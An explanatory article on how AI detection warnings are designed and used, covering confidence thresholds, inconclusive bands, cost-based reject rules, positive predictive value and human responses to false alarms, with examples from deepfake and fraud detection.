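# Advisory and decisive AI warnings: how people respond to flags, confidence thresholds and "inconclusive" results

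## What is an advisory AI warning, and what makes a warning decisive?

An AI warning is a message that an automated classifier shows to a person when a case resembles what the classifier is designed to detect, such as a tumour on a scan, a weapon in a suitcase or a fraudulent telephone call. Most warnings are advisory, meaning that the person who reads them, such as a clinician, baggage screener or bank customer, decides what to do and may disregard them. A warning is decisive if it triggers or blocks an action automatically, or if the person who receives it must obey it. Researchers have studied how people work with imperfect alarms since at least the 1960s, for a long time mainly in aviation and industrial control, and most of the vocabulary for AI warnings comes from that work.

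### One call, from score to action

Telnyx, which sells telephone services to software developers, documents how its detector of synthetic voices works on live calls. When a call comes in, the service streams the caller's audio to the detector, which by default has 15 seconds to return a result. The result contains a label (real, fake, or a notice that nobody spoke) and a classifier score, a number that shows how strongly the case resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.87 in the documentation's example. A second figure, 94.5%, shows how consistently the model classified the audio from one moment to the next. Sample code compares the score with a threshold, the score at which the system's output changes from one category to the next. The threshold is 0.8, so the code ends the call.

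Nobody has seen a warning at this point. A comment in the same code suggests sending the call to a fraud queue instead. An employee there could receive a flag (the message shown when the score passes the threshold) and would have to choose between questioning the caller, ringing the customer back on a known number and carrying on. A synthetic voice doesn't prove fraud, because someone who has lost the ability to speak may use one honestly. The two versions use the same detector, score and threshold, and a line of code determines whether the warning is decisive or advisory. Telnyx recommends a middle course, in which a high score with low consistency may call for further verification instead of an immediate hang-up, and a detector failure should never block the call.

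### The scale from advisory to decisive

A warning's place between the two ends depends mostly on what happens if the person does nothing.

The silent log is at the advisory end. The Telnyx sample code records every result, but it has no instruction for a call labeled "fake" with a score of 0.7, so it would only log that call. Next is the passive notice, which is visible but requires no response. *PITCH* (2024), a study that gave callers audio challenges meant to expose voice-cloning software, tagged suspicious calls "Deepfake-likely" and left the user in control.

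An interruption goes further, because the person has to deal with it. Google's *Use Scam Detection* explains that when a call is likely to be a scam, a Pixel phone shows a notification, makes a sound and vibrates, and the user taps either "Not a scam" or "End call". The feature is off by default. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a stronger interruption. If someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen with a caller who is not in their contacts, the phone shows a warning and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. This warning is triggered by a fixed rule rather than a score, but the user still decides, as with the scam call alert, and can go ahead with the transfer after the pause.

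With a default action, the warning takes effect unless a person acts to undo it. If software diverts a suspicious call to a queue, for example, the call stays there until an employee releases it. An automatic block goes further, because the person can't override it at the moment of decision. The Telnyx hang-up is one example. Another is a rule in Android 16 that, according to Android Authority, stops users from turning on accessibility services for any app during a phone call, because scammers talk their victims into granting those permissions.

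*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. A fraud detector that flags calls for an employee automates the first two almost completely and leaves the other two to the employee. A detector that hangs up on suspicious calls itself automates all four. The framework builds on an older ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in which the change from advice to default action falls between two adjacent steps: on one, the computer acts if the person approves, and on the next, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts.

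Whether a warning is decisive therefore depends on how people set up the system around the classifier. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made this a setting in Voice ID, a call-centre product whose support ended in May 2026. According to AWS's *EnrollmentJobFraudDetectionConfig*, a reference page for programmers, a fraud flag during the bulk enrolment of customers' voices stopped the enrolment under the default value, FAIL, but let it go through under IGNORE. An employer can also make a warning decisive without changing the software, by ordering staff to end every flagged call. An advisory warning may also become decisive in practice when staff lack the time to question it.

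### Outputs with more than two categories

A single threshold produces a binary alarm, which either warns or stays silent. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has three or more states that show how likely the danger is. Wickens and Colcombe tested both kinds on student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). The binary version turned the border of a traffic display red, or spoke the word "conflict", when another aircraft threatened to come too close. The graded version added an amber border, or the word "traffic", for cases near the limit.

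Designers can also set two thresholds. Scores above the upper one produce a warning, scores below the lower one produce a clearance, and scores in the inconclusive band between them produce no verdict. Withholding a verdict is called abstention, whether or not the user learns of it. The US broadcaster NPR tested several audio deepfake detectors in a report that Michigan Public (2024) carried. Under revised definitions of the results, one tool returned "inconclusive" for 32 clips and a wrong answer for five. The other providers reported probabilities and had no inconclusive category.

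An "inconclusive" result can also have causes other than a middling score. According to AWS's *Enroll callers in Voice ID in the Contact Control Panel (CCP)*, an inconclusive authentication usually meant that the caller had not spoken for the required ten seconds. An agent could fix this by keeping the caller talking, but more speech may do little if the voice really is halfway between two categories.

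### Why most correct-looking flags can be wrong

A detector makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a failure to warn when something is wrong. How often its warnings are correct depends on the rates of both errors and on the base rate, which is the share of cases where the thing it is meant to detect is present.

Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector flags 95% of fraudulent calls and 2% of honest ones. Over 100,000 calls this gives:

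| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest calls | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All calls | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The detector flags about 21 calls in every 1,000. Of the 2,093 flags, 95 are correct, or about 4.5%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). In general, with base rate p, hit rate H (the share of real cases flagged) and false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless cases flagged), Bayes' theorem gives

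PPV = H × p ÷ (H × p + F × (1 − p)).

An employee who took every flag as proof of fraud would be wrong about 21 times in 22. The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance of fraud from 0.1% to 4.5%. Whether a 4.5% chance justifies asking a follow-up question or ending the call depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Unflagged calls are almost always legitimate, as only 5 of the 97,907 are fraudulent.

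PPV depends on how common fraud is as well as on the detector. If one call in ten is fraudulent, the same detector's PPV rises to about 84%. Vendors' accuracy claims usually leave this out. Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, claimed a 99% detection rate with fewer than 1% false positives, as Biometric Update reported, and its chief product officer concluded that very few deepfake frauds would get through. That follows if the figures are right, but it doesn't tell us how many flags would be correct. At one deepfake per 1,000 calls and a false-positive rate of 1%, only about 9% would be.

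The base rate also affects how to read the score itself. Telnyx describes its score as the probability that the audio is AI-generated. For that to be true, the score must be calibrated, so that 87% of all calls scored 0.87 turn out to be synthetic. Suppose a score was calibrated on a test set in which half the voices were synthetic. If it were then used without adjustment on a phone line where 1 in 1,000 voices is synthetic, a call scored 0.87 would have about a 0.7% probability of being synthetic.

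### Sensitivity and criterion

Engineers could reduce false alarms by building a detector that is better at telling fraudulent calls from honest ones, or by raising the existing detector's threshold. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology that treats every yes-or-no judgement as a noisy measurement compared with a cut-off, uses one number for how well a detector tells the two kinds of call apart and another for where its threshold is set.

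Sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion, c, measures the readiness to say "yes", with lower values for greater readiness. Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, once a function z has converted each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The cockpit experiments illustrate the difference. With a neutral threshold, the binary collision alarm of Wickens and Colcombe flagged 36 of 46 real conflicts and 10 of 34 harmless passes. With a lower threshold, it flagged 42 of the conflicts and 16 of the harmless passes. Its sensitivity, or ability to tell conflicts from harmless passes, hardly changed (d′ was 1.33 with the neutral threshold and works out at about 1.4 with the lower one), while c fell from roughly −0.1 to −0.6. The second alarm missed fewer conflicts because it went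 off more readily, which also produced more false alarms.

For the fraud detector above, d′ is about 3.7, far higher than in the cockpit. Its owner could raise the threshold until it flags only 0.1% of honest calls. If the scores follow the normal curves that the theory assumes, the detector would then catch about 73% of frauds, down from 95%, and PPV would rise from 4.5% to about 42%. Only higher sensitivity could reduce missed frauds and false alarms at the same time.

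Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and that false alarms increase further when hazards are rare. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the conflict alarms may be false. More than 70% of the alarms in their own study were correct at both settings, but more than half of the simulated aircraft were on conflicting courses. Laboratory studies often use base rates this high, so their results may not apply to a fraud desk.

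### Compliance and reliance on silence

In 2001 the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer proposed treating people's responses to a warning separately from their responses to its absence. Compliance means acting as a warning suggests. Reliance, in Meyer's sense, means not checking when no warning appears, and "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it. An employee may well do both, complying by questioning every flagged caller and relying on silence by letting every unflagged caller through.

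In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make warnings less credible, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence, because they make silence less credible. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers that appeared for two seconds. Most of the images were preceded by a red cue, which signalled a "threat", or a green cue, which signalled none, and the researchers varied how often each colour was correct. They measured compliance as how much a red cue lowered the students' own criterion, compared with images without cues, and reliance on silence as how much a green cue raised it.

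The separation held in only one direction. Whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time made no detectable difference to how students responded to red cues. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave green cues no weight, even though green was correct in 90% of cases, so false alarms had damaged trust in the all-clear too. With about 15 students in each condition, the study is only weak evidence that the accuracy of green cues doesn't affect compliance, but the effect of false alarms on reliance was clear. If that effect carried over to the fraud detector, where 95% of flags are wrong, employees might start spending time checking unflagged calls too, even though the detector is almost never wrong about those.

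Recent research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly, to mean following any kind of system output, as John Lee and Katrina See already did in their 2004 paper on "designing for appropriate reliance". Wickens and Colcombe call this broader notion "dependence". The meaning of "over-reliance" therefore varies. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, use the narrow sense, in which over-reliance is trusting the absence of an alarm too much and over-compliance is accepting every alarm without confirming it. In the broader usage, over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

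Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own examination of the case, leads to over-reliance. The cry-wolf effect, the decline in response to warnings after many false alarms, leads to under-reliance whenever the next warning is true. Under-reliance can reduce performance even with a good detector. Wiczorek and colleagues found that, in the conditions with the most accurate cues, students who had both the image and the cue reached a d′ of 2.05 in their first block of trials with cues and 2.39 in their second. They would have reached 3.03 if they had ignored the image and followed the cue.

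## How are confidence thresholds and the inconclusive band set?

An organisation that runs a classifier can clear a case, act on it or have a person review it. If it knows the probability that the case is positive, and can assign a loss to each kind of mistake and to review, it can work out which option has the lowest average loss. The inconclusive band is the range of probabilities in which that option is review. C. K. Chow worked out this rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970. His early work was on machines that recognised written characters and could "reject" a character instead of guessing, and researchers still call abstention the reject option.

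### The cheapest option

Suppose that missing a fraud costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a review costs 2, in whatever unit the organisation likes. For a call with probability p of being fraudulent, the average costs are:

- clear the call: 100 × p
- act on it, for example by hanging up: 10 × (1 − p)
- review it: 2

Without the option of review, there is a single threshold, where clearing and acting have the same expected loss. Solving 100p = 10(1 − p) gives p = 10/110, or about 0.09. Treating a missed fraud as ten times as bad as a false alarm therefore means hanging up on callers who are 90% likely to be honest, which may seem harsh.

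If calls can also go to reviewers who are always right, clearing a call has a lower expected loss than reviewing it only if 100p is less than 2, which means p below 0.02. Acting has a lower expected loss than reviewing only if 10(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p above 0.80. Every call between 0.02 and 0.80 should therefore go to a reviewer. In general, if the losses from a miss, a false alarm and a review are M, A and r, the band runs from r ÷ M to 1 − r ÷ A.

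In its best-known form, Chow's rule treats all errors as equally costly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, in which an error costs 1, withholding a verdict costs c, and the classifier should withhold when p lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2 the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. At c = 0.5 it closes, because the likelier class is wrong at most half the time, so choosing it never costs more on average than withholding. With the fraud costs above, the band closes once a review costs more than about 9.1, which is the average cost of either clearing or acting on a call at the single threshold.

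*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) shows how much the width of the band depends on the penalties assigned to errors. Tortorella trained a small neural network to diagnose diabetes, using a set of 768 patient records, and tried seven combinations of penalties, keeping the penalty for giving no verdict at 12.5. In the four combinations with a penalty of 50 for a miss and 25 for a false alarm, the best rule had no inconclusive band. When those two penalties doubled, the band covered only scores between 0.20 and 0.25. At 400 and 200, it ran from 0.10 to 0.90, and 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones received no verdict. A classifier that abstains on most cases may therefore be set correctly for the penalties its owner chose. The test set contained only about 77 records, so the percentages are rough.

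### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they miss 20% of frauds and wrongly flag 10% of honest calls. The average cost of a review is then the fee of 2, plus 0.2 × 100 × p for missed frauds and 0.1 × 10 × (1 − p) for wrongly flagged honest callers, which comes to 3 + 19p. This is lower than the cost of either clearing or acting when p is between about 0.04 and 0.24, so the inconclusive band covers that range.

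The lower end of the band has barely moved, but the upper end has fallen from 0.80 to 0.24. At p = 0.5, hanging up has an expected loss of 5 and a review has one of 12.5, because the reviewer would let one fraud in five go ahead. Fifty-fifty calls are therefore not worth sending to this reviewer, even though they are the most uncertain. The error rates may also change when reviewers learn that the detector's result was inconclusive, and the band would then have to move again.

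In 1980, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a version of this calculation for medicine, with two thresholds for deciding when to order a test. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises the model, doctors should rule a disease out if its probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and investigate further if it is in between. The test plays the same role as the reviewer does here. If the fee for a review is zero, the formulas above are the same as those in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023).

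Their review includes thresholds for using Xpert, a rapid molecular test, in patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis. Researchers derived these thresholds from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases. For stable inpatients, the test was worth using when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. The range was 0.08% to 23% for unstable inpatients, who could suffer far more harm from a delay in treatment.

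Estimating the harm from each kind of error is harder than calculating a threshold from it. In a Rwandan study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, 28 health professionals said they would start treating tuberculosis at an average probability of 52.5%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold between 2.7% and 11.9%. A survey of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh found an intuitive threshold of 25% and calculated ones of 2.0% to 5.9%. This may be because clinicians give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to a death from an untreated disease. A company that ships a detector with a default threshold makes this kind of judgement for its customers, even if unintentionally.

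### The fraud calls with two thresholds

In the earlier example, 1 call in 1,000 was fraudulent, and a single threshold flagged 95% of fraudulent calls and 2% of honest ones. Suppose the owner keeps that threshold as the lower of two and adds an upper one that catches 60% of frauds and flags 0.05% of honest calls. Over 100,000 calls this gives:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
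| Above the upper threshold | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Between the thresholds | 35 | 1,948 | 1.8% |
| Below the lower threshold | 5 | 97,902 | 0.005% |

The PPV of a warning is now about 55%, up from 4.5% with the single threshold. A call marked "inconclusive" on this line is probably harmless, but it is about 18 times as likely to be fraud as the average call. An employee who took "inconclusive" to mean a 50% chance of fraud would overestimate the risk nearly 30-fold.

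Clearing all 1,983 calls in the middle band would let 35 frauds through, at a cost of 3,500. Reviewing them all would cost 3,966, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. At these prices, reviewing the whole band costs more than clearing it, because the owner has set the lower threshold too low.

Raising that threshold to the score at which a call has a 2% chance of being fraudulent would fix this. If the scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, the detector would then flag about 85% of frauds and 0.4% of honest calls. About 360 calls would need a review, and about 25 of them would be fraudulent. Reviewing these calls would cost about 720, while letting them all through would cost 2,500. The higher threshold would leave ten more frauds per 100,000 calls unreviewed, which would cost 1,000, but it would save more than 3,000 in reviews.

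### Limits on errors or workload

Many organisations can't say what a miss costs, but they can say how many errors they will tolerate or how many cases their staff can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method for them that requires only two limits on how often the classifier may abstain, without costs or probabilities. The method searches for two thresholds that satisfy both limits on the classifier's ROC curve, a plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.

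*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google's researchers limit errors in their detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made by its AI models. The team sets aside two groups of images, one with the watermark and one without. For each new image, the software calculates what share of the unmarked images scored at least as high and what share of the marked images scored at least as low. If the detector calls an image watermarked only when the first share is 0.1% or less, it will wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of unmarked images. The smallest share the calculation can give is 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of images in the group, so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 images. To hold both error rates at their limits, the team has to let the share of inconclusive results vary.

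In the team's tests, the detector found 99.98% of watermarked images after common edits such as cropping and compression, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of images without a watermark. If 1 in 1,000 images had a watermark, about half of the detector's positive results would be wrong.

Other teams choose thresholds that limit the share of cases sent to people. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. The team's software tried pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that gave the highest accuracy without sending people more than a set share of the images. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the AI system on 97.2%. A perfect division of the images between the two would have reached 99.4%, so they often failed on different images. The team settled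 on sending 1% of the images to people, which already improved the expected accuracy. But that estimate used labels from volunteers who had worked without the AI system, and the team's own experiment later showed that people's accuracy changes with what they learn about the system's decision.

Capacity matters on the fraud desk too. The original band holds 1,983 of every 100,000 calls, which would take about 165 hours to review at five minutes each. If staff can't review them all, they should take the cases where a review saves the most. If reviewers are always right, these are the calls near the single threshold of 0.09, where clearing and acting would each cost about 9.1. The band should then shrink towards 0.09 from both sides, as it would if reviews became more expensive. At a cost of 5 per review, it would run from 0.05 to 0.50.

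### Learning to defer

An inconclusive band treats all cases with the same score alike, even though reviewers may be better at some than others. For example, an employee may recognise a regular customer's voice but have no idea about a first-time caller. "Learning to defer" methods train the software to predict when a particular person will do better than the classifier, and to pass those cases to that person. The software may then pass one call to an employee and decide another with the same score itself.

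The training data typically include past cases with the correct answer and the expert's answer. The aim is to minimise the number of final errors, whether the software or the expert makes them, but that number changes in jumps and is hard to optimise directly. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss. They have to prove that a system that does well on the surrogate also makes the right choices about deferring, a property called consistency. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave a consistent surrogate for problems with any number of classes and one expert.

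When several experts are available, the cost of sending a case can differ for each one. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), this cost is the cost of the expert's errors plus a known fee, calculated the same way as the fallible fraud reviewer's 3 + 19p. Suppose the fraud desk also has a specialist who charges the same fee of 2 but gets only 2% of calls of either kind wrong. At p = 0.5, the specialist costs 3.1 on average, hanging up costs 5 and the ordinary reviewer costs 12.5. The call should therefore go to the specialist, although hanging up would be better if only the ordinary reviewer were available.

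Such a system has to know how good each reviewer is, and reviewers have limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) addresses both problems in fraud detection. Its method estimates each analyst's chance of error from past cases, needing only one analyst's decision per case, and then assigns the whole batch to minimize total expected cost within the analysts' capacity. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. But the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and each test used a team of nine simulated analysts, who don't get tired or change their habits when they notice that they receive only the hard cases.

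### What breaks a band

All of these calculations can fail if the score doesn't mean what its users think it means. Chow's rule needs a calibrated probability, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls exact knowledge of it "impossible in practice". The score in the earlier example was calibrated on a test set where half the voices were synthetic, so it was far too high for a phone line where only 1 voice in 1,000 was synthetic. If every synthetic voice on that line is a fraud, a raw score of 0.80 means only a 0.4% chance of fraud. A manager who applied the cost calculation's thresholds of 0.02 and 0.80 to the raw score would, among calls scoring just above 0.80, hang up on hundreds of honest callers for every fraud. The correct inconclusive band for the raw score runs from about 0.953 to 0.99975.

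Errors in the estimated probabilities matter, however, only when they move a case across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if the upper threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether a case has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when errors do move cases across a threshold, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections, and proposes giving each class its own reject threshold.

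A band can also go out of date without any change to the software. If a wave of fraud raised the base rate from 1 in 1,000 calls to 1 in 100, and the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the share of frauds among the inconclusive calls would rise from 1.8% to about 15%. At the costs used above, an organisation without reviewers should clear the average inconclusive call before the wave but hang up on it once the wave begins, even though employees would see the same "inconclusive" label in both cases. Updating the probabilities requires an estimate of the new base rate, which fraud teams often get only weeks later, when customers complain.

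An inconclusive band can miss unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) both distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A case is ambiguous if it resembles both classes, and novel if it resembles little in the training data. Two thresholds on a score are designed to catch ambiguous cases. A novel case can receive any score, including a very high one, so catching it requires a separate check of how far it lies from the training data.

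Some false positives score too high for any plausible inconclusive band to include them. In 2026, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours of his death, and the detector Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* that comparisons with other footage from the café confirmed that the video was genuine. They suspect that a filter or light edit had blurred the background.

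Ordinary handling of a file can have the opposite effect. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, an article for investigative journalists based on tests in February 2024, describes a faked call in the voice of President Biden. A detector rated a downloaded copy 74% likely to be fake but a re-recording of the same audio "highly likely real". Detectors have changed since then, so those scores are out of date. But phone lines also compress sound and add noise, so a band set on clean recordings may not suit phone calls.

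Fraudsters may degrade their audio on purpose if an inconclusive score is enough to get them through. Suppose that in the example above, every fraudster whose call would have scored above the upper threshold added enough noise to fall just below it. The band would then hold 95 frauds instead of 35, but the queue would grow only from 1,983 calls to 2,043, which a manager might not notice. If the fallible reviewers checked the whole band, 24 frauds would get through instead of 12. If the organisation accepted inconclusive calls without review to save time, all 100 frauds would get through. The tests in GIJN's article show that lowering a score this way took little skill in 2024. The testers asked an image generator for blur and low resolution, and a detector then flagged a fake image of an explosion at the White House with only low confidence.

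Attackers can aim for the inconclusive band more easily if they can see their scores. *SynthID-Image* suggests limiting how many queries per second a user can send to the detector, which slows trial and error. An organisation can also respond to an inconclusive result with a check that doesn't depend on the audio, such as calling the customer back on a known number.

### The bands that companies publish

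Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detectors, sets a higher inconclusive band for audio than for video and images. Finn's help page for customers, *How do I interpret model scores (%) for image, video and audio?*, gives a "suspicious" range of 55% to 65% for audio and 45% to 55% for video and images. Scores below the range mean "authentic" and scores above it mean "AI-generated", so a score of 60% is "suspicious" for a voice recording but "AI-generated" for a photograph. The company recommends that a person review suspicious videos.

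The page gives no error rates for these ranges and doesn't explain how the company chose them. Under Chow's rule, if the scores were calibrated probabilities and reviewers were always right, a band from 45% to 55% would be correct only for a customer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad and a review almost half as bad as either. The audio band would suit someone for whom a false alarm is about 1.6 times as bad as a miss. Few banks would describe their costs that way. Finn compares the percentages to a risk score, and customers would do better to treat them as one and measure how often each range is right on their own recordings.

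Google lets developers set the thresholds for SynthID Text, its watermark for AI-generated writing. According to Google's documentation page *SynthID*, the detector can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and developers adjust two thresholds to reach the false-positive and false-negative rates they want. This is clearer than a fixed percentage, because the thresholds correspond to error rates that anyone can check. However the thresholds are set, though, thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's score. Factual answers also carry a weaker watermark, because there are fewer ways to vary their wording without making them less accurate.

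Google's Gemini app shows users no score when they ask whether Google's AI made an image. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists two common reasons for an unclear result: the image had too little detail to carry a watermark, or the AI edit was too small. These reasons are more informative than the word "inconclusive" would be, since neither means that the image has an even chance of being fake. A clear negative means only that the app found no watermark from Google's AI tools, so the image may still come from another company's generator.

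A middling score can also reflect disagreement about what counts as a positive. In spring 2026, Blachez and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 45 images through five detectors and counted any score of 50% or more as "AI-generated". They used three versions of 15 real photographs connected with the Iran war: the original, one with a light AI touch-up, and one with an edit that changed its meaning. The detectors called the originals AI-generated 13% of the time overall, with rates for individual tools ranging from zero to 40%. For the lightly touched-up versions, individual rates ranged from 27% to 93%. The founder of Sightengine, one of the lenient tools, said its basic model looks for images that AI has generated entirely or edited heavily, while a co-founder of ScamAI, the strictest, said any trace of an AI filter counts. A wider inconclusive band wouldn't settle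 that difference, because the two companies are measuring different things.

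## Why do people ignore correct warnings?

People learn how often warnings are right, and when most are wrong, they start to disregard the correct ones too. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described this cry-wolf effect in a 1984 book on false alarms. A low threshold and a rare event are enough to cause it. With the single threshold on the fraud desk, only 4.5% of flags were correct. A new employee would have an even chance of seeing at least 15 false alarms before the first fraud, and about one chance in ten of seeing at least 50. The detector would still be working as designed, and the next flag would be as likely to be correct as the first. The low threshold is meant to reduce misses, but if an employee ignores a correct flag, the fraud goes through just as it would after a miss.

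Rarity also changes how people judge the cases themselves. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024), people tried to pick out deepfakes among short videos of faces, without help from a detector. They caught 73% of the fakes when half the videos were fake, but only 55% when a fifth were. Their ability to tell fake videos from real ones hardly changed, but they were less willing to say "fake". So when fakes are rare, a flag is less likely to be correct, and people are also less inclined to agree with a correct one.

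### Answering all alarms, some or none

An operator who has no way to check an alarm can only answer it or ignore it. If missing a real problem is as bad as answering a false alarm, the best policy is to answer every alarm when more than half of them are correct (a PPV above 50%) and none when fewer than half are. Alarm researchers call answering all or none "extreme responding". Many people instead answer roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be correct, which is called "probability matching".

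When most alarms are false, matching leads to more mistakes than ignoring them all, though it looks like a sensible compromise. If 30% of alarms are correct, someone who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 70% of the time. Someone who answers 30% of them at random is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and still misses most of the real events.

In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues tested people's responses to alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were correct, and only about one in ten responded to all or none of them. In the same year, David Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were correct, but slowly when only 25% were.

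### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of PPVs in four experiments with 256 students in total. The students played operators in a chemical plant. Containers arrived about six times a minute, and an automatic system showed a green light if it classified the contents as acceptable and a red one if it didn't. Students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, while doing mental arithmetic for points.

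The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers between groups, from 5% to 81%, so the alarm's PPV (the share of its warnings that were correct) was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Students practised with feedback and then saw the alarm's true error counts, so they knew how far to trust it. Misses and false alarms carried the same penalty.

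In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was correct. When the PPV was 70% or 90%, 16 of 21 students answered almost every alarm. When it was 50% or lower, 16 of 35 ignored at least 90% of alarms, including about a third of the students at 50%. Another 16 answered some alarms and ignored others, usually answering a larger share than they would have by matching their response rate to the PPV. The remaining three answered almost every alarm, including one student for whom 90% of the alarms were false.

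The second experiment gave 80 students a button that showed the container's real condition. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students usually checked, and no student in the two groups with the lowest PPVs ignored nearly all the alarms. Students responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10% but only 82% at a PPV of 70%, because those with the better alarm often followed it without checking.

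| PPV | No check possible | Check available | Check available, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Split between ignoring and mixing | Check | Check |
| 50% | Mix | Check | Check |
| 70% | Follow | Check | Follow |
| 90% | Follow | Follow | Follow |

The table gives the most common response in the first, second and fourth experiments. In the third, with 60 students, checking took longer, about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often at every PPV, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms.

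A heavier workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to operate a set of coolant valves. The 12 students whose alarms were correct only 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and three ignored more than 90%. Students whose alarms were correct 70% of the time mostly followed them without checking. The cry-wolf effect could therefore return at a fraud desk when the phones are busy, even if employees have a way to verify flags.

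Students with the least accurate alarm lost points by checking so much, because checking took time away from arithmetic. At a PPV of 10%, checking an alarm raised the expected score by 0.4 points compared with ignoring it, while eight seconds of arithmetic earned about one point at the pace students reached in the first experiment. Ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 10% carries the same 10% risk of error as following one with a PPV of 90%, yet students accepted that risk far more readily when following the alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by obeying an alarm than for one made by ignoring it. The cover story of a chemical plant may also have made a miss seem more serious than its effect on the score.

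These experiments probably make the check look better than it would be in practice. It always revealed the truth, which a call back to a customer may not do. Answering an alarm also took only a couple of clicks, whereas in a real plant it can take a lot of work, so the students may have followed alarms more readily than real operators would.

### Do false alarms also weaken trust in silence?

In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley challenged Meyer's idea that false alarms reduce only compliance with warnings. They compared a perfect alarm with two imperfect ones. One gave false alarms but never missed an event, and 56% of its warnings were right. The other missed events but never gave a false alarm, and its silences were right 56% of the time. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses reduced only reliance.

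One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, so false alarms affect their opinion of the whole system more. In a 2011 study, Stephen Rice and McCarley found that this imbalance shrank when the system didn't announce its false alarms with an explicit message. But visibility can't be the whole explanation. In the digit-search experiment by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, students learned after every image whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error equally visible, yet false alarms still made them less likely to rely on the system when it gave no warning.

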